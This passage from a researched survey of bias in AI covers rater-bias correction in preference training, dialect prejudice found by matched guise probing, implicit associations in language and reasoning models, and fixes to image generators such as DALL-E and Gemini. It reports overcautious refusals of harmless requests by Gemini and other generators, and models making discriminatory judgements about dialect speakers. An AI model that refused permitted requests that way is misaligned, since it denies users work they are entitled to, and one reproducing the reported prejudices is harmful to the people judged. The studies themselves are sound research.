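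Elle tried the same approach on reward models, adding descriptions such as "I was born as a female" to the prompt. The models usually matched the described group's opinions less well with the description than without it. A developer who relied on such simulations would record the model's assumptions about a group as the group's preferences.

### Subtracting the raters' bias

Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, keeps the existing raters and tries to estimate how much each one favours a particular feature, such as a woman's name. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

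chance that rater k prefers X to Y = logistic(r(X) − r(Y) + θₖ × (g(X) − g(Y)))

Here g is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θₖ is rater k's bias towards the feature. When both answers have the feature, or neither does, the extra term is zero and the comparison counts as usual. When a rater chooses the answer their bias favours, the training program attributes part of the choice to the bias and changes the chatbot less than it does when the choice goes against the bias.

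In the experiment with simulated raters, this method removed 81 to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names. The researchers found no public dataset with identified raters and answers containing such names, so they also tested the method on real raters' preference for long answers, where it removed about half of the extra length that ordinary training had added. There is still no evidence that it works on real raters' social prejudices.

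The mathematics also has a limit that more votes can't remove. Suppose two letters are identical except that a woman signed one and a man the other. Rater A chooses the woman's letter 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1, and rater B chooses each letter equally often, a gap of 0. Two explanations fit these votes equally well:

| Explanation | Real advantage of the woman's letter | A's bias | B's bias |
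|---|---|---|---|
| A favours women | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B favours men | 1 | 0 | −1 |

We can tell from the votes that A favours the woman's letter by 1 more than B does, but not which of them is unbiased. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general, because raising every rater's bias by the same amount and lowering the real advantage by that amount leaves every predicted vote unchanged.

When the letters are identical, most people would reject the second explanation, since a signature doesn't make advice better. Other features are more disputed, and somebody has to decide how much of a shared preference is bias. A longer answer may be padded or more thorough, and a rater who prefers standard English may be prejudiced or may be choosing what suits a formal letter.

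In BA-DPO, the developer makes that decision by setting how often the chatbot should produce the feature. By default, the method keeps the rate the model had before feedback training, including any bias from pretraining. The developer can instead choose a target, such as equal numbers of men's and women's names. The method removes only the biases the developer specifies. When Ferrara and colleagues corrected for just one of two biases in the simulated votes, the other remained, along with part of the first.

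The researchers call these choices normative and recommend involving the people they affect. They also point out that the method estimates each rater's prejudice, and that a company should treat these estimates as personal data. An employer could use them to dismiss workers whose judgements differ from the majority's, even though the votes can't show that the majority is right.

### Raters under strain

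A rater's judgement may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who read distressing material for long periods may begin to favour answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance, but they have not measured this effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and it isn't clear how often the people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions.

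Their calculations show why a small shift could still matter. Suppose raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the reassuring answer. If they would otherwise choose each answer half the time, the reassuring answer's overall share rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap is ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. With a β of 3 and equal starting probabilities, the chatbot would give the reassuring answer about 59% of the time.

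Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. It would also provide less information than hiring the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, and shared conditions produced a correlation of 0.1 between ratings within a group, their ratings would be about as informative as those of 48 independent people.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing whether raters' preferences change over a working session or after many disturbing prompts. Outsiders can check whether finished models give distressed users unusually strong reassurance, but this wouldn't establish the cause, since a company may have designed its chatbot to be warm. A direct test would need records of who rated what, when, and after reading which material, and those records belong to the companies. An auditor who found a change would also have to decide which judgements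 to trust, because reading many messages from people in distress may bias a rater's judgement of what helps those people, or improve it.

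## Prejudice against a dialect that feedback training leaves in place

Tests such as StereoSet refer to groups by name, so they can't detect prejudice against the way people speak. Since 1960 researchers have measured reactions to speech with the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear the same message in two accents or languages and judge each speaker's character. Because the message is the same, a difference in their judgements indicates an attitude towards the way of speaking.

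Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) applied this technique to language models and African American English in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. *Nature* published the study in August 2024 as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

### Matched guise probing

The researchers started with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each adjective on a list.

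association of an adjective with the dialect = average of log(P(adjective | dialect version) / P(adjective | standard version))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the standard one. Its score is log 2, about 0.69. If "intelligent" has a probability of 1% after the dialect version and 2% after the standard one, its score is −0.69. The model is still five times as likely to call the dialect speaker intelligent as lazy. A high score therefore means that the dialect raises a word's probability, which may still be low.

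A second version of the test used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. This is more realistic, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things, but differences in topic could then explain part of the result. The two versions gave mostly similar results, and the paper's main figures combine them.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Facebook's RoBERTa and Google's T5. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through feedback training.

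### Adjectives from the 1930s

The adjectives came from a series of surveys called the Princeton Trilogy. In 1933, 1951 and 1969, researchers gave students a list of adjectives and asked them to pick the five that best described each of several ethnic groups. Another team repeated the exercise in 2012. For comparison, Hofmann and colleagues also ran a version of their test that named race instead of using dialect.

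| Source | Five strongest adjectives |
|---|---|
| People on Black Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People on Black Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, race named | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2, dialect only | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
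| GPT-4, dialect only | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The covert stereotypes, which appeared in response to dialect alone, were closest to the oldest survey, from 1933. GPT-3.5's ranking scored 0.47 against that survey and 0.23 against the 2012 one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and chance gives about 0.16. The overt stereotypes, which appeared when the prompt named race, were closest to the 2012 survey.

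Stereotypes can be expressed in flattering language. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3, Gemma 2 and a small GPT-4 model generated text repeating stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing in extremely positive language.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any researchers have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because the surveys asked people openly about a named group, and some may have hidden their views. A fairer comparison would show people the same tweets, and other experiments suggest that they too would react to the dialect. In one experiment the paper cites, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi as more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English.

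To check whether the models were simply reacting to unusual spelling or grammar, the researchers tested eight features of the dialect separately, such as "finna" for "about to" and leaving out "is" or "are". Each feature strengthened the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features had a larger effect. The researchers also report that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard English adequately explained the results.

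### Jobs and verdicts

The team then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so the dialect made a typical job about 4.5% less likely. The jobs most strongly linked to standard English included psychologist, professor and economist, while those linked to the dialect included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian.

Across the models, jobs with a stronger link to the dialect tended to have less prestige, and the strength of the link accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. The pattern was clear in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. In GPT-3.5, the only feedback-trained model in this part of the study, the correlation was close to zero and could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 linked the dialect especially strongly to music and entertainment.

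In each of two imaginary trials, the only evidence was a tweet that the defendant had supposedly written, and it had nothing to do with any crime.

| Outcome | African American English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death, not life, for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The researchers counted whichever outcome the tweet made more likely relative to a neutral prompt, so the rates don't estimate what a chatbot would recommend, and only the gaps between dialects matter. The dialect increased death sentences by about a fifth and convictions by about a tenth. The conviction gap appeared in all four models tested, and the death-sentence gap in all except T5.

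### What changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Hofmann and colleagues examined feedback training by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model that had not received it. They rated how favourable the top five adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2. They also measured how much more strongly each model associated Black people or the dialect with the 1933 stereotypes than with other adjectives.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
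|---|---|---|
| Favourability, race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, but the covert measures did not change significantly. A covert strength of 0.187 means the dialect raised the probability of the 1933 stereotypes by about 21% relative to the other adjectives, compared with about 17% in GPT-3.

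The paper describes feedback training as teaching models to "mask their racist attitudes on the surface". The numbers are equally consistent with a simpler description, that the training changed how the model continued text that named Black people much more than how it continued text in their dialect, which doesn't require the model to hide an attitude.

The comparison is also too small to show that the covert stereotypes stayed the same. Judging by the published averages and spreads, their strength could have fallen by about 15% or risen by about 60%, so the comparison provides little evidence that feedback made the dialect prejudice worse. There is stronger evidence that the overt stereotypes improved more than the covert ones. Even on the most generous reading of the data, the covert adjectives became about half a point more favourable, while the overt ones improved by almost 1.3 points.

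It is less certain that feedback caused the contrast. GPT-3.5 was a later commercial model, and OpenAI may have changed other parts of its training. Its post-training also included example answers, which could have improved the overt associations without feedback from raters.

### Repeating the training

A better test is to measure the same model before and after feedback training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning to What?* with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They trained it with three methods on preference data that Anthropic had collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless, then repeated matched guise probing.

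None of the methods changed the covert pattern much, though the overt associations changed more easily. The results were similar with another base model (Mistral), two other preference datasets, and three passes through the data instead of one. These experiments are better evidence than the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, because the researchers controlled the training.

However, the surviving pattern differed from the one in the earlier study. Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. Its job associations were closer to the earlier result. When the tweets in the two dialects were unrelated, it associated less prestigious jobs with African American English.

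The training was also light. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights. When they first trained Llama 3 on example answers, as developers usually do, even the overt associations barely changed. Training that hardly affects overt stereotypes is a poor test of whether covert ones are unusually hard to change. Meta's chatbot version of Llama 3, which had much more post-training, had a flatter covert pattern, but it associated nearly all traits more strongly with standard English. Post-training can evidently change how a model responds to the dialect without necessarily making the model neutral.

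Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the prejudice enters during pretraining, from web text that includes parodies of Black speech. Developers try to counter openly racist text, but at the time of the study they took no comparable steps against dialect prejudice. According to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Kalluri thinks developers had either ignored the problem or not known about it.

Preference data contains little that could correct this prejudice, because raters almost never see the dialect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) searched two public collections of preference data for prompts in African American English and several other varieties of English. Their software, which tends to overcount dialect in users' requests, flagged only 0.81% of the prompts in one collection and 0.64% in the other.

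Kou and colleagues mainly studied whether models reply in the user's variety of English, rather than how models judge speakers. They followed ten series of open models through each stage of training. One base model, OLMo-2-7B, adopted a user's British spelling to some extent (0.171 on a scale where 1 means replies vary as much as the requests do) but almost never adopted features of African American English (0.022). After preference training, these figures had fallen to 0.058 and almost zero, respectively.

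Although the replies looked uniformly standard, preference training in all ten series favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, once the researchers had allowed for how likely each reply was before the training. They chose that analysis after planning the study. The analysis they had planned gave results in the same direction in nine series, but a clear result in only two.

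The researchers also added preference pairs in which the better answer used the user's dialect. Nothing changed until these pairs made up a third of the data, and the model then began inserting dialect into some replies to people who had written in standard English. So preference training can change how a model handles dialect, but here it took far more such examples than ordinary collections contain.

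### Models that pass explicit tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar contrast without using dialect. They studied eight feedback-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. For example, it correctly declined to guess on 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ.

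The researchers then gave the models a mixed list of words and asked them to write one of two group labels beside each. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight positive words, such as "lovely", and "black" beside all eight negative ones, such as "awful". The score for this test is

bias = share of "black" words that are negative + share of "white" words that are positive − 1

Random assignment scores about 0, and GPT-4's answer scores the maximum, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Across four categories (race, gender, religion and health), the models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

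The racial results depend heavily on the labels. The word "black" produced the strongest results, but it also describes a colour with many gloomy associations in English. Bias was smaller with African or Arab names, and there was none with Asian or Hispanic names.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) investigated this ambiguity by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Agreement with openly racist statements fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the word test, the share of answers linking "black" with bad things, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model scored 38.5%, a slight lean in favour of the Black names.

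The researchers looked inside a smaller Llama 3 model and found that, after post-training, it was more likely to represent the ambiguous words as colours. They propose that safety training works only when the model represents the topic as race. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on 431 prompts that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, each paired with an answer that treated the words as racial. This reduced its bias on the word test from 97.3% to 42.4%.

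That is good evidence for their explanation of the word test. It also makes the 91.4% hard to interpret as racism, since the model may have been sorting words by colour. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly understand it as racial. Dialect doesn't have this ambiguity between colour and race, so Hofmann and colleagues' results are stronger evidence of prejudice against people.

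### Extra steps for unstereotypical pairings

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can measure how much text a model needs for a task. Lee and Lai's 2025 preprint, *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, uses this measure to imitate the timed Implicit Association Test. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in November 2026.

In one condition, the researchers told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family". In the other, they reversed the instruction. In both, they gave the model a name, such as Steve, and counted the tokens (words or parts of words) in its reasoning. They ran ten such tests on five models, based on tests that Caliskan and colleagues had used on word embeddings.

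OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. The effect was moderate to large in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects in eight of them, and two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, mostly followed the same pattern.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on race and gender, using more tokens for the stereotypical pairings. It often identified the task as an Implicit Association Test in its reasoning. It also refused 21% of the tasks, and 84% of those refusals were for stereotypical instructions. o3-mini refused only 6%, but 85% of its refusals were for instructions that went against the stereotype. Lee and Lai attribute the difference to how the companies trained the models, though they could not examine that training.

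The test measures how much reasoning a model uses, not whether it would choose a prejudiced answer, because the instruction specified the answer. The same four models also needed more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words, so they may reason longer whenever an instruction is unusual. The extra reasoning does indicate that they had learned the usual associations, but a model can learn a stereotype without acting on it.

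Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning reduces biased answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models showed less bias on word-association tasks when they reasoned first. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant reduction across ten models. The effect may depend on the model, as the token counts did.

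### Dialect tests on newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three models tended to give the standard versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones.

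When the models rated one tweet at a time, the gaps were mostly small or moderate. The gap was largest in ratings of how articulate a tweet was, which might partly reflect the tweet's formality, and negligible in ratings of determination. Most gaps grew when the models saw both versions together, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half on average.

Labelling each tweet with its dialect often widened the side-by-side gaps. The researchers present this as a contradiction of Hofmann and colleagues, but that earlier study named a race and left out the dialect, whereas this one named the dialect and kept the tweet. A model could easily avoid insulting Black people when their race is named and still mark down text labelled "African American English". The result is, however, evidence against the idea that models would treat dialect speakers fairly if they recognised the dialect.

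Kondapally and colleagues also trained the Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. The gaps shrank for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement often disappeared when it rated them side by side.

The broadest recent evidence is Törnberg's test from early 2026, in which all 19 models rated speakers of the dialect as less worth hiring, while Black names slightly helped. Hofmann and colleagues found the same split between overt and covert cues in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in these tests.

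### From associations to decisions

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the Implicit Association Test predicts behavior, and similar measures have had mixed success with language models. Bai and colleagues therefore asked their models to make decisions as well as respond to word lists. When GPT-4 invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then assigned one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other a workshop on management, it tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for a secretary's job and candidates with white-sounding names for an executive's.

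In GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high at a word-test score of 1 as at a score of 0. If half its decisions were discriminatory at a score of 0, about 73% would be at a score of 1. Jia and colleagues also found that models with stronger implicit associations made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

The link between GPT-4's word test results and its decisions comes partly from the study's design. The model did the word test and the decision in the same conversation, so its first answer could have influenced its second. The decisions also used the same stereotypes as the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using the word test as an early warning of where to look, a more modest role than predicting decisions.

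GPT-4 was much less biased when it assessed one person at a time than when it chose between two. It approved of a woman studying science 91% of the time and of a woman studying humanities 100% of the time. Employers who use a model to rank applicants against one another may therefore get more biased results than those who have it score each application separately. But the side-by-side tests probably exaggerate the danger, because the two people differed in almost nothing except group or dialect. The model had little else on which to base a choice, whereas real applicants also differ in experience and qualifications.

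Researchers using matched guise probing can ask a model for a decision directly, as Hofmann and colleagues did with trials and Törnberg did with hiring, so the method depends less on a link between associations and decisions. Those decisions were hypothetical, and the models based them on only a short text. An employer could test a real screening system the same way by submitting each complete application twice, with the personal statement in a different dialect each time.

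## Attempts to correct image generators

A chatbot can write about a doctor without mentioning the doctor's sex or race, but a picture of a doctor usually has to show a face, which suggests both. Users quickly notice what kinds of people image generators depict, and by 2022 developers were trying to change this.

### From captions to faces

Image generators learn from pictures and captions, mostly collected from the web. In a diffusion model, the leading design of the early 2020s, the training program adds random noise to a picture and the model learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. If most of the pictures captioned "software developer" show white men, a model that draws white men for that caption will usually have a lower error in training.

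*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) tested Stable Diffusion, a freely available generator, by generating 100 faces for each of ten occupations and classifying them with a model called CLIP. CLIP classified all of the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women. It classified 99% of the software developers as white, whereas 56% of software developers in the US workforce were white. CLIP is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so it may share some of the generator's associations.

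The evidence on nationality is mostly examples. The generator drew a shiny new car for an American man and broken-down ones for Ethiopian and Iraqi men. Everyday objects were easier to measure. When the prompt didn't name a place, 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens looked more like the generator's North American versions than its Asian or African ones.

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. To avoid assigning a gender to each face, they generated 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that named genders and ethnicities, and sorted them into 24 clusters by appearance. They then matched pictures of people in 146 occupations to these clusters. The table groups the occupations by the share of women among US workers and shows how many pictures fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

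| Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

DALL-E 2 had the largest gap, although OpenAI had already announced two corrections to it.

### Filtering out sexual and violent pictures

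The first correction repaired a side effect of a safety measure. In a 2022 post about DALL-E 2's training data, OpenAI said it had removed sexual and violent pictures so the model would not learn to draw them. People labelled examples of each kind, and OpenAI trained classifiers on the labels to search hundreds of millions of pictures. It set the classifiers to catch nearly every harmful picture, even if they also removed many harmless ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

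OpenAI measured the effect by training two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full collection and the other on the filtered version. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first drew more men than women, and the second drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the web pictures may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

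These reductions seem too small to explain the change in the CEO pictures. If the captions had mentioned men and women equally often, filtering would have lowered women's share from 50% to about 48%. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have amplified a small difference. OpenAI did not publish counts of the CEO pictures.

OpenAI set the filter on the assumption that removing harmless pictures would do little harm, since it could train the model on more data later. This assumption was not reasonable because the filter's mistakes affected men and women unequally.

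OpenAI's repair was reweighting, the method Amsterdam later used on its welfare data. Another classifier looked at each remaining picture and estimated whether it came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection:

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gave a picture an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered collection, its weight was 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the image generator's error on that picture counted four times in training. Pictures that resembled the removed ones therefore compensated for their absence. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would recognise broad kinds of picture rather than learn the filter's exact rule.

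With the weights, "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original frequencies, and GLIDE behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data, which had also drawn more male CEOs than female ones. The repair used the unfiltered web pictures as its standard, and OpenAI described bias in those pictures as a separate and harder problem.

For the next model, OpenAI replaced some of its broad filtering with narrower filters for material such as graphic sexualisation. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this kept more pictures in the training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

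### Words the user did not type

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a second correction to DALL-E 2, which applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

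The announcement did not explain how the technique worked, but users found out by asking for pictures of signs without specifying the text. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research typed "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign with the word "BLACK". The system had apparently added "black" to the end of the prompt, and the model had put the word on the sign. OpenAI told the magazine that it added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

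Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, objected that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called it a "sticking plaster". The added words did leave the trained model unchanged, though someone who wanted varied pictures of firefighters could still get them this way. The bigger problem is that the technique depended on several assumptions.

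OpenAI's 2022 change to DALL-E 2 treated a prompt as neutral if it contained no word for race or gender. "A Viking" contains neither, but most people would expect a Viking to look Scandinavian. OpenAI also chose the world's population as the standard for the mix of people in the images. That standard would make about half of all firefighters women, although women are a minority in most fire services, and would give a user in Lagos the same mix of people as a user in Oslo.

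The technique also addressed only who appeared in a picture. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 now drew people of various skin tones and both sexes for prompts about occupations, but still gave an African man a more worn-down house than an American man. When they asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person seemed to be listening to someone else.

Even the improvement for occupations is uncertain, because Luccioni and colleagues later found DALL-E 2 the least varied of the three generators they tested. They used the developer interface and couldn't tell whether OpenAI was changing their prompts. Bianchi and colleagues chose striking examples and did not measure how often the additions worked.

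With DALL-E 3, prompt rewriting became routine. ChatGPT expanded a user's short request into a detailed prompt for the image generator. In early trials, most of the people in the pictures were white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe a wider range of people. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning and introduce biases. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

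OpenAI scored how well different rewriting methods produced the behaviour it wanted. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting by another language model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the instructions alone, partly because the second step would have slowed the system.

### Gemini's soldiers and senators

In February 2024 Google gave its chatbot, Gemini, the ability to generate pictures of people. Users soon posted results that included Black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms and American Founding Fathers of colour. The Verge's *Google apologizes for "missing the mark" after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) reports that a request for "a US senator from the 1800s" produced what appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first female senator, who was white, served in 1922. The Verge argued that such pictures erase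 a real history of discrimination. Morris (2024) reported in Fortune that Google had paused the feature by 22 February.

Some complaints were about pictures of present-day people. A former Google employee asked for pictures of a Swedish woman and an American woman and got almost exclusively women of colour. Women of colour live in both countries, so no single picture was false. The dispute was over how often they should appear, which is harder to settle than what German soldiers looked like in 1943.

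In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan said that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

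Google had assumed that diversity was appropriate unless the prompt ruled it out, and its system was poor at recognising prompts that did. OpenAI's rule for DALL-E 2 had a similar weakness, because the prompt "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race. Raghavan did not describe the tuning in detail, so it isn't clear whether Google also added words to prompts.

### Political bias or a careless fix

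Elon Musk and others called Google "woke". *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (Douthat, 2024), a New York Times column, makes the argument more fully. Douthat accepted that a rule meant for stock images might have produced the historical pictures. But users also reported that Gemini refused to draw groups specified as white while drawing other groups. Its written answers seemed to lean the same way; for example, it argued for having no children but not for having a large family. Douthat thought these results revealed the views of people at Google, and that such views would matter more if AI became much more powerful.

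Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until Google fired her, disagreed in Time. She thought Google had correctly foreseen that an uncorrected model would show too many white people, but had applied a "one size fits all" remedy. In her view, it should have listed the ways people would use the product, including to illustrate history, and planned for each. She suspected that Google had prepared for the pro-white bias because it was an obvious public-relations risk.

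Mitchell's explanation is enough to account for the soldiers, because a rule that varies the race of anyone whose race the prompt leaves open would produce them whatever its designers' politics. Her explanation accounts for the refusals less well, because general caution should have affected requests for every group. If Gemini did refuse requests for white people more often, something in its training or instructions made it more cautious about those requests. The evidence that it did so is weak, because it consists of examples that users chose to post, and many of those users were already critical of Google.

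The historical errors are easier to test for. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a set of 756 fact-checked cases to measure how much accuracy a generator loses when its prompt includes a diversity instruction. To reduce this loss, they had a language model recall or look up the gender and racial make-up of the historical group and add it to the prompt, which significantly improved accuracy while preserving diversity.

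### Defaults in recent generators

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested whether a prompt can be neutral. In January 2026, Balestri used four near-synonymous prompts to request 1,600 photorealistic pictures from each of two models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, and classified the faces with software.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
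|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The software classified about 96% of the people in each generator's pictures as white, and none of those in Google's as Black. Balestri used the developer interface, whereas Google had made its 2024 correction in the Gemini app, so this doesn't show that Google had reversed the correction. The race figures are also doubtful, because a separate measurement of skin colour showed many medium tones in Google's pictures, though make-up and lighting may explain some of them.

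Labelling errors may also affect the results of *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which compared how four generations of Stable Diffusion depicted 20 occupations. On average, women's share of the pictures was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. Depending on the model, 80% to 92% of the cleaners pictured were men, although 46% of real cleaners are women. In Luccioni and colleagues' study, by contrast, captions of the pictures of cleaners mentioned women more often than the labour figures would suggest. The two studies used different prompts and gender-identification software, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

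Users can try to correct a picture themselves by asking for what they want. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one that left a characteristic open, one that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for its opposite. For scenes where Qwen-Image, Alibaba's generator, drew the stereotype in all three of its pictures for the open prompt, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When the researchers asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man every time. In 2022, Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", and most of the faces it drew had dark skin.

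Dai and colleagues also tested GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 (a newer Google model) and Stable Diffusion 3 on the open prompts. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is the most stereotyped, all four generators averaged between 3.1 and 3.5. These averages overstate how common stereotypes are in general, because the researchers kept only the scenes where Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, about two fifths of those they wrote. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of the prompts, mostly ones related to race, religion or profession. The prompts did not name the characteristic in question, so many of these refusals look like the excessive caution that Raghavan described two years earlier.

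*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found that asking for diversity made pictures from Google's Imagen 4.0 much more varied but had a limited effect on DALL-E 3. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform set of people with another.

A language model that interprets the prompt can add to the problem. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) found that four generators that use one produced less varied people than four that don't. The generators differed in other ways, so the researchers also removed the developer's built-in instructions from the language model. Its interpretations of neutral prompts then contained far fewer gendered words. They then had the language model identify likely stereotypes in each prompt and write new instructions to avoid them. This made the people more varied, and Qwen-Image's score on a standard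 test of following prompts barely changed (from 0.877 to 0.874).

Their measure of bias treats equal numbers from every group as ideal. Luccioni and colleagues used the US workforce as their standard, and OpenAI used the world's population. If women make up 13% of US workers in an occupation, a generator that drew them at that rate would meet the workforce standard but fail the other two.

Any automatic correction also has to identify the stereotype that a prompt is likely to produce. Dai and colleagues scored their correction methods on both reducing bias and keeping the requested scene. The combined score improved by up to 9.5 points when the researchers supplied the stereotype, but by at most 2.9 points when the methods had to find it in a database.

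## Advice that changes with a person's nationality

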